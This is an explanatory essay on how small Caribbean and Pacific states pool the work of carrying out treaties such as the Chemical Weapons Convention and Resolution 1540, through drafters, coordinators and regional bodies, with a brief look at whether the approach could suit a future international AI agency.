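# Regional pooling of treaty implementation by small states, and whether it could work for an AI agency

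## Why small states struggle to carry out treaties, and four ways of sharing the work

Many treaties take effect only through national law. A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, gives up chemical weapons and promises to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to produce them. Implementing legislation is the statute that gives such a promise legal force within the state, and the competent authority is the office that applies the statute and deals with the treaty body. Small states often lack the people to draft the legislation or run the office. Some pool the work by sharing the drafting, staff or legal authority that a treaty requires. Regional pooling exists in weapons control, crime, aviation and fisheries, among other fields.

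Some proposals for an international AI agency would admit or certify only states that have national AI laws. No such agency exists as of December 2026. If governments set one up on those terms, a country of 100,000 people would have much the same tasks as under older treaties, and about as few officials to do them.

### One duty, from signature to the courtroom

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example because the treaty's own body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), reports each year on each member's progress in carrying it out. The article requires each state to ban people from doing what the state itself has renounced, and to punish those who do it anyway.

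Ratifying a treaty takes less work than carrying it out. In most Commonwealth countries a treaty has no force in the courts until parliament passes an act. *Bridging The Implementation Gap In The Revised Treaty of Chaguaramas* (2016) suggests that this may be one reason members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) have been slow to carry out even the treaty that governs their own organisation. One Caribbean Attorney General's Chambers advises governments to consult the agencies concerned before they take on a treaty.

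After ratification, a ministry official has to work out which existing laws touch the subject and what is missing, then write instructions for a legislative drafter, a lawyer who specialises in turning policy into statutory text. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists seven things that a bill implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention needs, even in a country with no chemical industry: definitions, controls on listed chemicals (with reporting of imports and exports), prohibitions, penalties, a clause extending the penalties to acts abroad, a power to make regulations, and a national authority. Cabinet has to approve the bill, and parliament has to find time for it. A minister then makes the regulations, which contain details such as the licence form or the list of chemicals.

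Enforcement starts only at this point. The authority licenses whoever handles the listed substances, and customs officers have to recognise those substances on a shipping manifest. If the country has chemical plants, someone must inspect them, and the law must give OPCW inspectors access. Police and prosecutors need to know enough to build a case. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from a London organisation that helps governments with implementing laws, reminds new members that they must also tell the OPCW what laws they have passed. Each state must also declare its trade in listed chemicals every year.

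The rules also change. In November 2019 the members agreed to add chemicals to the list of those most tightly controlled, and the change took effect for all members in June 2020. Five years later, 82 of the 193 members had it in their national law, some of them automatically. Another 99 had either not made the change or not told the OPCW about it.

The OPCW's count as of 31 July 2025 shows roughly where states stall in carrying out the treaty. All but one (Somalia) had named a national authority, which a government can do by letter. The other measures require legislation, and fewer states had them. The basic prohibition was law in 153 states, a power to make regulations in 142, and a clause covering nationals abroad in 132. Only 130 had all seven measures, 28 years after the treaty came into force. States report these figures themselves, and the figures cover only legal texts, so a country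 can have all seven measures without ever having carried out an inspection. Some governments reported less legislation in 2025 than they had before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor domestic record-keeping.

### The shortage of drafters

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and, according to its Attorney General, Wilfred Abrahams, too few legislative drafters. In October 2026 he told 56 newly admitted lawyers that the shortage had left the government's legislative programme "completely hamstrung", and that anyone who qualified in the field within 12 to 18 months could expect a job (Jamaica Gleaner, *Attorney general warns of shortages in criminal law, legislative drafting*, 2026). In 2022, when he was minister of home affairs, he had blamed the same shortage for delaying a child justice law that had existed on paper for two years, as Henry reported in *Drafters in short supply*.

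The complaint is much older than that. The Jamaica Observer (2007) reported that drafters were in great demand and short supply across the Caribbean, and that the Commonwealth planned to run a three-month drafting course in the region over five years. According to CIDA (2019), consultants who toured CARICOM countries for Canada's aid agency in late 2011 heard of bills that had waited more than five years. They also heard why earlier remedies had helped only a little. The University of the West Indies taught drafting as a two-year course in Barbados, so mid-career officials from other islands had to leave home to attend. Governments also hired foreign specialists, but struggled to keep the work going once the specialists left.

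Canada then paid for IMPACT Justice, a project that trained drafters, among other things. By September 2019 it had trained 43 people, according to its director (Barbados Today, *Improving access to justice*, 2019). That is about three for each of the 14 states in the project. Global Affairs Canada's *Summative Evaluation of the JURIST and IMPACT Justice Projects*, conducted by outside evaluators, concluded that the region now had trained drafters, but that the small countries' lack of money and staff threatened what the project had achieved. Abrahams gave his speech three and a half years after the project closed.

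Michelle Daley, a drafter who became president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel in 2026, traces much of the delay to the ministries that instruct drafters, which have too few policy analysts. When a ministry's instructions lack detail, the drafter has to learn the subject, find out what the officials want and look up what other countries do. The job can then take twice as long, she told the Jamaica Gleaner for *Bad research, bad laws* (2026).

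The chemical weapons record also suggests that long delays can come after a bill is drafted. Of the 27 states with no reported legislation, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft bill. Some of these drafts have sat for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs to start again. The reasons the OPCW lists are mostly political and administrative: more pressing business, elections that bring in ministers who have never heard of the subject, departments that do not coordinate, and officials who move on. Only "a few" countries cite a lack of technical expertise in drafting. Drafting may be less of an obstacle here than under other treaties, since the OPCW reviews draft bills for any member that asks.

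The same caution applies to AI drafting tools, which Daley considers a useful starting point for a skilled drafter. Their weakness in the Caribbean is that many laws are not online in any one place, so a tool has to piece the law together from news stories that mention it, as Daley explained in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026). Better access to statutes would fix that, but governments would still have to get bills onto the cabinet agenda and station trained officers at the docks.

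### Enacted, in force, operating

A law is enacted once parliament has passed it, in force once it binds people, and operating once a staffed authority applies it. Years can separate these stages. Many acts take effect only on a date a minister sets later, or have little practical content until regulations are issued, and passing an act does not in itself provide the staff to apply it.

The Pacific islands faced all of these difficulties after the attacks of September 2001. Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September, obliged every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism, to be able to freeze terrorist funds quickly, and to report on its progress to a new committee. Plachecki's *Beyond the Southern Cross* describes what happened next in Samoa, Kiribati, Niue and Tokelau.

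Samoa, with about 180,000 people and lawyers of its own, had a terrorism act by 2002. Kiribati, with about half as many people, passed an extradition act and a proceeds-of-crime act in 2003 with outside help. It was still a long way from operating these laws a year later, when its president, Anote Tong, told the UN General Assembly that passing laws was "but the beginning of the process" and that enforcing them would be an immense challenge.

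Niue, which has fewer than 2,000 people and governs itself in association with New Zealand, was held up at an earlier stage because it had no maritime security act. New international rules on port security were to start on 1 July 2004, and the United States was restricting ships that had called at unsecured ports, so Niue stood to lose its shipping. A regional body had model regulations ready, but Niue could not use them without an act of parliament authorizing them. Its assembly passed a short act solely to let the government make the regulations. Plachecki concludes that the result satisfied the written requirements but did little in practice against terrorism.

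A similar problem arose in aviation. Niue's law on aircraft offences referred to a 1965 New Zealand extradition act that New Zealand had since repealed, and anyone who wanted to apply the law had to find the act's text as it stood in 1974. A model law written elsewhere cannot account for such details of a country's existing law.

Reporting was a separate burden. New Zealand pressed the UN committee to lighten it, and one idea under discussion was a single joint report for the islands. Plachecki records no decision on that idea.

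Small states have had the same trouble outside counter-terrorism. *Implementing International Environment Instruments in Small States*, a 2005 Commonwealth Secretariat paper for law ministers, describes small members that had joined most of the main environmental conventions but often had not carried them out fully, or at all, because they lacked resources. Daley, in the Jamaica Gleaner, calls an unenforced statute a useless piece of paper, and CIDA notes that new child protection laws in Jamaica and in Antigua and Barbuda were not properly enforced for years after they passed.

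### Small size and low capacity

There is no single definition of a small state. Vigilance reports in *Small States and the Commonwealth Secretariat* that the Commonwealth counted 32 of its 53 members as small, most with fewer than 1.5 million people (membership has since grown). The hardest cases here are smaller still, with between about 50,000 and 500,000 people. Size here means population, while capacity means the trained people, money and working routines that a government can put to a task.

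In the OPCW's country lists, some very small states have more complete legislation than much larger ones. Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Kiribati and Nauru have all seven measures. Kenya, Tanzania and Mozambique, with tens of millions of people each, have reported no legislation, and Nigeria has reported only part. Wealth does not guarantee full legislation either. Iceland, Andorra and San Marino are rich but have gaps, which the OPCW attributes to priorities. Barbados and the Bahamas, well off by regional standards, have reported draft bills but no adopted law.

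There is some evidence from public financial management that small size matters even after allowing for poverty. In *Capacity constraints and public financial management in small Pacific Island countries*, Haque, Knight and Jayasuriya compared assessments of how well 118 governments manage public money, starting from the fact that the Pacific islands scored below countries of similar income. Their journal version links the lower scores to small population. Budgeting is not treaty work, and a correlation across countries could well have other causes. But the mechanism they describe would also apply to treaties, because the islands fall behind where a task needs specialists, who are hard to train and easy to lose. In *Small isn't always beautiful*, Haque, Knight and Jayasuriya (2013) say that small islands will have to "import" some skills permanently.

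A rich microstate may have too few cases to keep one inspector busy, and it can solve that problem by sharing an inspector with its neighbours. A large state that cannot pay or keep its officials gains much less from pooling with others in the same position.

### Four forms of pooling

Governments that decide to share have four broad options, here in rising order of the authority they hand over.

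| Form | What the states share | What stays national |
|---|---|---|
| Regional coordinator | An official who helps several governments with bills, plans and reports, and has no power to decide for them | Every legal act, from the bill to the prosecution |
| Common text (a model law) | A draft statute, written once for the region | The vote: each parliament may adopt, change or ignore the text. Each state also finds its own staff |
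| Shared staff | Drafters, inspectors or other specialists who work for several states | The statute, and normally the formal decision to grant or refuse a licence |
| Shared regulator | One regional body whose decisions have legal effect in several states | The decision to join, the law that gives the body's rulings effect, and normally police and criminal courts |

Each form helps with a different part of implementation. A model law supplies a draft, but 25 of the 27 states without chemical weapons legislation already have a draft. A coordinator can follow up on a stalled bill with each ministry and help with the annual reports. Neither provides people to open containers at the port. Shared staff or a shared regulator can do that, but both require a government to accept an outsider's judgement about what happens on its own territory.

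Drafting laws is hard to centralise fully because every new law has to fit the constitution of the country that passes it. The consultants in CIDA's study met another obstacle: "No country wants another writing its laws". They still recommended more regional collaboration, provided that donors planned regionally and carried out the work country by country.

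## What sharing saves, what it costs, and why some regional bodies last

A shared office saves money when it costs less than the national offices it replaces, once the states have also paid for coordination. Let F be the yearly cost of one national office and P that of the regional office. C is the cost of coordination: meetings, travel, and the officials in each capital who deal with the regional office. A group of k states then gains from pooling if

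P + C < kF

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a treaty calls for eight different skills, so six states each need eight specialists at US$80,000 a year. Separately, they would spend US$3.84 million a year. None has enough cases to keep eight people busy, so a regional office of 14 can serve all six for US$1.12 million. Each government also keeps a liaison officer at US$60,000, which adds US$0.36 million, and meetings cost US$0.2 million. The total is US$1.68 million, a saving of US$2.16 million a year.

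The regional office could grow to 40 specialists and the group would still save a little. The saving depends much more on the assumption that each state would otherwise have hired eight people. If the six states split the cost equally, each pays US$220,000 to the regional body and US$60,000 for its own liaison officer, or US$280,000 in total. A government that would have paid for a full national office saves US$360,000. One that would have hired only two specialists pays US$120,000 more than it would have alone. For a government that would have done nothing, the whole US$280,000 is a new cost. If all six would have hired only two people each, pooling would raise their combined spending by US$0.72 million. F should therefore be what a state would actually have spent, which may be far less than what the treaty requires.

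Some governments do not pay their dues to regional bodies. Dornan and Newton Cain (2013), in *Regional Service Delivery among Small Island Developing States of the Pacific*, report that several island governments resisted paying even US$1,000 towards a regional centre that advises on telecommunications rules. Any government can afford that sum, so the officials probably saw little value in the service.

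Unpaid dues matter because membership is voluntary. Dornan and Newton Cain point out that in a federation such as Australia, the constitution obliges the states to hand over certain functions, whereas a Pacific government can leave a regional scheme whenever the benefits look too small. In the example, if one state left and the office stayed the same size, each of the other five would pay US$324,000 instead of US$280,000. With three members left, each would pay US$500,000. With two, each would pay US$720,000, which is more than a national office costs.

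### How large a group should be

Adding members spreads the fixed costs but makes agreement harder. Andriamananjara and Schiff (1998), in *Regional groupings among microstates*, built a model of this trade-off. They had international negotiations in mind, where a very small state has little bargaining power and too few people to cover every meeting. In a later version by Schiff (2010), in *Small State Regional Cooperation, South-South and South-North Migration, and International Trade*, the benefit to each member, per issue negotiated, is in its simplest form

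B(k) = R(k) − x/k − A(k)

R(k) is what each member of a group of k gains from the negotiation. It grows with the group, but by less with each new member. The cost of negotiating alone is x, which k members can split. A(k) is the cost to each member of reaching a common position. It rises faster and faster as the group grows, and it is higher when the members' interests differ.

The savings from adding members shrink quickly. If members split a cost x equally, growing from two members to three saves each a further x/6, but growing from six to seven saves only x/42 more. Beyond some size, a new member raises the cost of reaching agreement by more than the benefit it brings. The group can grow larger before this happens when its members are alike, when outside negotiations are expensive, or when there are many issues to discuss, since the same meetings and staff can then deal with all of them.

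Entry rules also affect the size of the group. Existing members have no reason to admit more states once the group reaches the size that benefits each member most, even though some states left outside would gain more from joining than the members would lose. In the model, an entry fee solves this by compensating the members. If any state may join for free, states keep joining until membership is worth no more than acting alone. The journal version, *Regional Cooperation among Microstates* (Andriamananjara and Schiff, 2001), compares the best size with the size that different entry rules produce.

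The evidence in these papers is mainly CARICOM, whose members took common positions in trade talks and, Schiff notes, traded votes to get their own nationals elected as Commonwealth Secretary-General. This example illustrates the model but does not test it. Carrying out a treaty also differs from negotiating one, because a state gains nothing from bargaining power when it licenses a laboratory. R(k), the gain from bargaining power, largely drops out, leaving only the savings from shared costs to weigh against the difficulty of agreeing. Other things being equal, the best group for sharing an inspectorate is therefore smaller than the best group for negotiating.

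Pacific fisheries fit the model fairly well. The Forum Fisheries Agency, which advises governments on managing tuna, has 17 members, too many and too varied to agree easily on limiting access to their waters. In 2007, for example, Niue had 1,398 people and Papua New Guinea had 6.3 million, according to *Shaping New Regionalism in the Pacific Islands* (Chand 2010). Eight of the members, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, agreed on limits among themselves, and the wider membership later adopted many of their measures.

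### Twenty schemes in the Pacific

The broadest evidence on pooling among small states comes from Dornan and Newton Cain's *Regional Service Delivery among Pacific Island Countries* (2014). They identified 20 schemes in which Pacific governments had pooled a service or tried to, reviewed the literature on them, and interviewed people involved in many of them. They asked whether each scheme had started, lasted, filled a gap in national services, and delivered a service, which excluded programmes that only trained national staff.

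They judged 11 of the 20 at least partly successful and seven mainly failures, and could not evaluate the other two. The successes include the University of the South Pacific, the fisheries bodies, and offices for trade promotion, tourism marketing and public audit. A regional airline and a shipping line failed as shared ventures, and plans to buy fuel and medicines in bulk never got past the planning stage.

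The count is only a rough guide. The authors concede that their judgements are subjective and that the schemes had different aims and lacked comparable data. One of the 11 successes is the Australian-led security mission to Solomon Islands, which cost A$2.6 billion over ten years and has little in common with a few small states sharing an office.

Only a few of the 20 resemble treaty work. The fisheries bodies did well, and so did a mostly donor-funded maritime programme that audits compliance with international shipping rules. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office was then in financial trouble and counted as a failure. The Micronesian Shipping Commission, through which three states regulate shipping, was one of the two schemes without a verdict, because nobody knows what services the islands would have had without it. These are too few cases to give a success rate for shared regulation.

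### Why some schemes failed

Distance does not explain why one scheme failed and another lasted, because the successful schemes had to cover the same ocean. The university has centres in all 12 of its member countries and teaches partly online, and satellite positioning has made it easier to manage fishing fleets. Distance still raises costs because staff have to fly between islands, and a solution that suits one country may not suit the next. It also counts against work that requires someone to be on site.

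Coordination also takes up officials' time, which is less visible than the money spent. An issue passes through subcommittees, senior officials, the ministers for that subject and then the foreign ministers before it reaches the leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body, according to PINA's *Forum Leaders face major decisions on Regional Architecture, Security and Partnerships* (2026). Small governments struggle to staff all these stages. The Cook Islands Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Immigration's *Cook Islands Calls for Stronger Resourcing and Accountability at PIF Budget FOC* records that Niue chaired a recent session on the Forum's budget because Palau, whose turn it was, had too much else to do.

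Governments also compete for the headquarters, which brings jobs and local contracts. Fiji has benefited from hosting many of the regional bodies. When five small states signed a memorandum on buying fuel together, several of them sought donor money to become the storage hub. The scheme had other problems too, since the larger countries had little to gain from it and nobody wanted to pay for common fuel standards. It ended when its own donor funding ran out. A regional body can survive a dispute over its location. The university has its main campus in Fiji, but it also has campuses in two other countries.

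The competition for jobs stems from the loss of what Dornan and Newton Cain call "sovereignty benefits", the donor funding, employment and local purchasing that come with running a service at home. The civil servants who would lose these benefits are few, well organised and close to ministers, while the larger public that would gain from a better regional service hardly notices. If the service improves, the regional agency usually gets the credit. This would explain why ministers endorse pooling in principle and then delay the laws and budgets it needs.

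A regional office may also hire away its members' few specialists. Suppose that each of the six states in the example starts with two. The new office needs 14, so it could hire all 12 and still have vacancies. The liaison posts would then go to people who know less about the subject, although the regional office depends on its liaison officers for information and for getting bills through cabinet. This risk is inferred from the numbers in the example. Dornan and Newton Cain's explanation concerns officials who fear for their jobs, not officials who leave for better ones.

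Donors paid for more than 80 per cent of the average scheme. Dornan and Newton Cain give the following accounts for four of the main bodies, in Australian dollars.

| Body and year | Total income | Dues from island members | Donors, including dues of rich members | Own earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islands Forum Secretariat, 2012 | $15.8m | 3% | 90% | 5% |
| Forum Fisheries Agency, 2009 | $13.4m | 4% | 59% | 37% |
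| Secretariat of the Pacific Community, 2011 | $89.0m | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| University of the South Pacific, 2011 | $82.4m | 34% | 21% | 45% |

A government that pays almost nothing for a service has little reason to check its quality, and the agency providing it has little reason to worry about what that government thinks. This dependence on donors continues. The Australian foreign ministry's *Mid term review Australia SPREP partnership* describes Australian money as crucial operational funding for SPREP, the regional environment agency. In Tavuli News' *Urges overhaul to maximize regional initiatives' impact amid tight resource competition*, a Solomon Islands official named Beck complained that the regional bodies all compete for the same donors' money and that their many workshops achieve little inside the countries.

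Still, donors have funded both successes and failures. The regional audit programme, which Dornan and Newton Cain count as a success, received NZ$2,600 in membership fees towards a budget of NZ$3.2 million. New Zealand's money kept the shipping line running for years without making it work as a shared service. A body can survive for decades because donors value it, so its age is weak evidence of its value to members.

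Uneven benefits explain the failures best. Air Pacific, founded in 1971, had seven island governments as shareholders. In 1974 it cut its flights to Solomon Islands to save money, and the government there protested that it had been left isolated without any say. Other shareholders, believing that the airline mainly served Fiji, would not put in more capital. Nauru and Western Samoa kept their own airlines, and Tonga planned one. By the end of the 1980s Air Pacific was in effect a joint venture between Fiji and the Australian airline Qantas.

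The Pacific Forum Line, a shipping company, had a similar problem. Its member governments wanted ships on routes that lost money but were reluctant to cover the losses. Dropping those routes improved the company's accounts but weakened its political support, and in 2012 the members sold it to Samoa. The tourism and trade promotion offices avoided such disputes by marketing the region as a whole and leaving national staff to promote their own countries.

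Commercial ventures may be harder to share than public services, regardless of who benefits. But a shared inspectorate would face a similar choice whenever two members wanted the same inspector in the same week. If it always went first to the member with the most business, the smallest members would pay for a service they rarely received.

### What sharing can add when it saves nothing

The cost condition assumes that the regional office does the same work as the national ones would. But often it does work that no member could do alone. Nauru, with about 10,000 people, could not afford to run a university. A state that would otherwise do nothing has no saving to calculate, so its decision depends on whether the work is worth the contribution.

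Part of that value comes from independence. In a very small country, auditors may well be related to the people they audit, or depend on them for promotion. Dornan and Newton Cain credit the regional audits with avoiding such conflicts of interest and with giving governments better information than the national audit offices could have produced. The same argument applies to an official who has to refuse a licence to the island's largest employer.

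A regional body that is independent of its members can still depend on its donors. The Office of the Chief Trade Adviser was set up to give 13 island states independent advice in trade talks with Australia and New Zealand, but its funding arrangements with donors hampered its work. Members can also find it hard to control a body that answers to a dozen governments with different priorities, because its managers can pursue their own aims.

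Dornan drew a narrower lesson for future schemes, according to RNZ's *Academics advise new approach to Pacific pooling resources*. He argued that regional bodies should advise national ones, for instance on a contract under negotiation, and let the national bodies provide the services. Such advice avoids most disputes over jobs and routes, but it is less useful to a state with no national office to receive it.

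### The Pacific's review of its own institutions

In September 2026, the Forum's leaders met in Palau and agreed to reform the region's institutions in phases through to 2030 (Ligaiula, 2026). The reforms come from the Review of the Regional Architecture, which goes back to a decision the leaders took in 2019 and covers nine agencies with different mandates, members and ways of working. Shortly before the meeting, Ligaiula wrote that the aim, according to the Forum's deputy secretary-general, Esala Nayasi, is for the agencies to work as one system.

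In 2025, a high-level panel proposed cutting the nine standalone agencies to five. The aviation safety office and the tourism organisation would join the Forum Secretariat, and the association of power utilities would join the Pacific Community. Mergers could reduce the burden of coordination, since governments would have fewer governing councils to attend. They would also give small agencies technical support from a larger one, which Dornan and Newton Cain thought the aviation office lacked.

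The leaders endorsed most of the panel's recommendations but put off the cut to five agencies, according to SPREP's *Implementing the Pacific Leaders Agenda Update on the 2050 Strategy* (2026), a paper for the environment agency's board. They also put off a proposal for a single mechanism, chaired by the Forum's Secretary General, to approve all outside funding for regional work. Both changes would have taken control away from existing agencies. SPREP, which would have remained separate under the plan, reminded its board that it is an independent organisation with its own treaty, governed by its own members.

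The consultancy KPMG and Sir Jimmie Rodgers, a Solomon Islander who had sat on the panel, worked on the deferred questions for part of 2026. The leaders endorsed their committee's recommendations in Palau, but Ligaiula's account of the communiqué names no agency that will merge or close. In Devpolicy's *Affirmed, noted, endorsed* (2026), Newton Cain and the journalist Stefan Armbruster counted the verbs in the same communiqué and found that the leaders "reaffirmed" something 38 times and "tasked" someone once.

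## The regional coordinator: CARICOM and Security Council Resolution 1540

A regional coordinator takes no authority away from governments, so the post is easier to agree on than a shared office or regulator. CARICOM appointed one in 2009 to help its members carry out Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and traffickers. O'Neil Hamilton, who had earlier worked at Jamaica's embassy in Washington, held the post for about ten years, possibly longer.

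### What the resolution demands

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it bound every UN member at once. A government can delay ratifying a treaty until it has written the necessary laws, but under Resolution 1540 governments had to find people to draft the laws after they were already bound.

Each state must make it a crime for private persons and groups to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons, or the missiles and other systems that deliver them. The law must also cover accomplices and financiers. Each state must also account for and guard weapons-related materials, police its borders against trafficking, and control exports, transit and transshipment (moving cargo from one ship to another on its way to a third country). The Council set up the 1540 Committee to follow each state's progress.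 According to the Committee's *Information Note* on a 2019 seminar in Belize, an expert working for the Committee stressed there that the duties to legislate and to enforce controls bind all states.

The resolution is softer on two other points. The Council "called upon" states to report what they had done, with first reports due by 28 October 2004, according to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*. The resolution also encourages national control lists of goods that need a licence, without strictly requiring them. But an export law is hard to apply without a list, because most of the goods are dual-use, meaning they also have civilian uses.

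Suppose a corrosion-resistant pump that could be used in either a fertiliser works or a nerve-agent plant passes through Kingston on its way to another country. A customs officer has to recognise it from the shipping documents and check it against the control list. A licensing office then decides whether it may travel on, and if the documents are false, a prosecutor needs an offence to charge. A coordinator can train the customs officer and supply drafts of the list and the statute, but only national officials with legal powers can refuse the licence or bring the case.

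### How CARICOM got its coordinator

Caribbean governments were slow to report to the Committee. *Latin America and the Caribbean 1540 Reporting* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2017) attributes this to their small size and to social and economic problems that seemed more urgent. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for example, sent its first report in September 2008, almost four years late.

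In June 2008, CARICOM's ambassadors at the UN recommended that the region carry out the resolution collectively. For the 2007 Cricket World Cup, the member states had already pooled police and soldiers under a single security plan, which Hamilton later said his committee had studied when looking for ways around the shortage of staff (Stabroek News' *CARICOM states moving together to implement WMD non-proliferation*). The World Cup is a limited precedent because it had a fixed opening date and was over in weeks, whereas export controls need permanent staff and have no deadline that the public would notice.

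In October 2008, CARICOM asked the Security Council for help with drafting laws, a regional coordinator and a series of workshops. By June 2009 the United States and Canada had responded to every part of the request, according to an unclassified cable from the US Embassy in Kingston, *OAS-CARICOM UNSCR 1540 Workshop* (2009). That month the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, ran a workshop in Kingston sponsored by Canada's foreign ministry and the US Department of Energy. Hamilton, the new coordinator, introduced himself there to officials from 12 governments. He planned to visit all 12 within eight months, and every CARICOM government was to choose a national contact point within 60 days. The programme formally began in January 2010, according to CARICOM's *United Nations Security Council (UNSC) Resolution 1540*.

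Outsiders paid for most of what followed. Hamilton reported in slides for a 2019 Parliamentarians for Global Action workshop, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention*, that Canada had put more than CDN$1.1 million into the programme's work since 2015. Spread over four years and CARICOM's 14 sovereign members, that comes to about CDN$20,000 per state a year, much less than a full-time specialist in each capital would cost. American money paid for other parts. It is less clear who paid Hamilton's salary in the early years, though Canada paid for a similar coordinator in Central America from 2011.

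CARICOM also needed a legal text, and by 2012 it had produced a Reference Legal Framework, with the 1540 Committee's help, to guide governments in building controls on the movement of weapons-related goods. The Committee had also brought in a University of Georgia centre on trade and security to help members with strategic trade laws, which control the export, import and transit of dual-use goods. Pacific governments had model provisions for the same resolution, but in both regions each parliament still had to pass its own act.

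### What the coordinator did

Much of the work was training. In July 2010 the programme worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the University of the West Indies to hold the Caribbean's first course in commodity identification, which teaches officials to recognise sensitive goods. According to CARICOM, it planned sessions for customs officers in 2011 with the OPCW and the World Customs Organization. Kaieteur News (2013) reported a workshop in Kingston on emergency response, and the Guyana Times' *GRA officers benefit from UN workshop of nuclear trafficking* reported that Hamilton urged Guyana's customs officers to look more carefully at goods passing through the country.

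The job also included getting national officials to talk to each other. When the 1540 Committee's experts visited Trinidad and Tobago in 2013, Hamilton joined the Committee's sessions on gaps in the country's controls and possible next steps. According to the Committee, a two-day round table there in October 2014 brought together 11 government bodies, from the Attorney General's ministry to the fire service, along with the company that runs an industrial port. In a small administration, these officials may each handle one part of the subject without anyone being in charge of the whole.

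Hamilton also handled relations with donors and treaty bodies. In July 2019 the coordinator's office wrote to the 1540 Committee on the region's behalf to request training for national contact points. The Committee's *Information Note* on the course records that Canada funded it and that officials from nine CARICOM states attended it in Barbados that September. Without a regional office, each of the nine would have had to make its own request or wait for an invitation.

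Hamilton saved work mainly by making one set of laws serve several instruments. A ban on private possession of chemical weapons meets duties under both Resolution 1540 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and he encouraged governments to treat the two together. He did the same for the biological weapons treaty and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. From 2017 he also sat on a regional body for health security, where he linked biological weapons to outbreaks of disease. Governments no longer had to treat each instrument as a separate project, but one coordinator had to cover a growing list of subjects.

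Ministers cared much more about guns and drugs than about weapons of mass destruction, and the same approach helped with this problem. The Stimson Center's workshops presented the resolution as a way to get better port security, since a scanner or trained officer that can find chemicals can also find cocaine. This argument kept officials interested and donors willing to pay. But it gave parliaments less reason to pass laws specific to weapons of mass destruction, because governments could improve port security without them.

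At a forum described in Wilton Park's *Strengthening strategic trade controls in the Caribbean*, the programme also worked on a licensing framework that members could adopt and a template for a control list. Hamilton acknowledged in his slides that the resulting Caribbean Control List had no legal force in any member state. He could not introduce a bill, sign a licence or hold a container at the dock, and each government remained responsible for meeting its obligations under the resolution.

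### The UN regional centre's work with five states

The UN Regional Centre for Peace, Disarmament and Development in Latin America and the Caribbean (UNLIREC) took on part of the job from about the start of 2014. The US State Department funded its work with Belize, Grenada, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, and the Dominican Republic, which is not a full CARICOM member. UNLIREC says it consulted these governments for 15 months before a workshop in March 2015. In a separate set of slides, it listed weak trade controls, weak enforcement and the lack of a robust legal framework among the problems.

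Each of the five states could get more attention than Hamilton could give to each of 14. Three days before the workshop, Grenada became the first Caribbean state to submit a voluntary action plan to the Committee for carrying out the resolution. Belize had a plan by 2017.

UNLIREC later wrote a licensing guide, a guide to control lists and a shorter "focus list" for the Caribbean. By 2019 Caribbean states could therefore draw on at least two regional lists, UNLIREC's and the one from Hamilton's programme. Belize, one of UNLIREC's original group of five, was still working on a national list that November. Templates were no longer scarce, but a national authority still had to choose one, give it legal force and train people to use it.

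### What the Committee's records show

The 1540 Committee records each state's measures in a matrix, a form whose fields follow the resolution's requirements. Its experts fill in the form mainly from the state's own reports, and the Committee publishes it with the state's consent. The experts enter an X where they found evidence of a relevant measure and a question mark where the evidence is incomplete or doubtful, and they leave a field blank when they have too little information. According to the Committee's *1540 Matrices*, an X does not prove that the state has fully met the obligation.

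In December 2020, more than 11 years after Hamilton started, the 1540 Committee (2020) approved matrices for Jamaica and for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines on the same day. Each matrix has 48 entries for national laws on borders and trade, covering 16 measures each for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Both states have an X in 17 entries. For each state, 12 of the 17 rest mostly on general laws about customs, ports and terrorist financing. Jamaica's other five all concern nuclear material, while Saint Vincent's all concern chemicals.

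Neither state had a catch-all clause, which lets officials stop an unlisted item they suspect is meant for a weapon, or end-user controls, which are checks on who will finally receive the goods. Jamaica's entry for making chemical weapons is a question mark, because the law it cites is the Firearms Act, which covers ammunition filled with noxious liquid or gas. Its entry for making biological weapons is blank. Some of the Xs also need careful reading. Jamaica's X for brokering nuclear material cites a section that provides for regulations on the subject, which does not show that anyone has written them.

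Saint Vincent has proper bans on chemical and biological weapons, with penalties of up to life imprisonment. But parliament passed them in 2003 and 1992, before the resolution existed, so they did not result from the coordinator's work.

Licensing is even more limited. Jamaica's nuclear act of 2015 provides for a regulatory authority that can license nuclear material and authorise its export. Saint Vincent's entry cites firearms and pesticides laws, each with its own board. Neither matrix records a licensing system for laboratories or plants that handle dangerous biological or chemical materials.

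The public record is patchier for the other members. Hamilton's 2019 slides list only Jamaica and Grenada as having relevant non-proliferation laws, and describe Grenada's as lacking the regulations needed for enforcement. The slides omit Saint Vincent's two acts, which include a ban carrying life imprisonment. Hamilton may have counted only laws that control trade, but the omission also suggests that it is hard to keep track of 14 legal systems from a regional office.

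| State | Reports and plans | Contact point | Law | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | Reports in 2005, 2013 and 2015 | Foreign ministry (2020) | Nuclear act of 2015; chemical and biological trade controls partial or blank (2020) | Nuclear authority |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Reports in 2008 and 2020 | Sent an official to the 2019 training | Biological act of 1992, chemical act of 2003; no specific biological export controls (2020) | Firearms and pesticides boards |
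| Grenada | First report by 2016; action plan in 2015 | Not recorded | Relevant law, without regulations for enforcement (2019) | Not recorded |
| Belize | First report by 2016; action plan in 2017 | In place by 2019 | National control list in preparation (2019) | Not recorded |
| Trinidad and Tobago | First report by 2016 | Sent an official to the 2019 training | No framework for dual-use goods, despite a large petrochemical industry (2019) | Not recorded |
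| Antigua and Barbuda | First report by 2016 | Updated in December 2025 | None on Hamilton's count (2019) | Not recorded |
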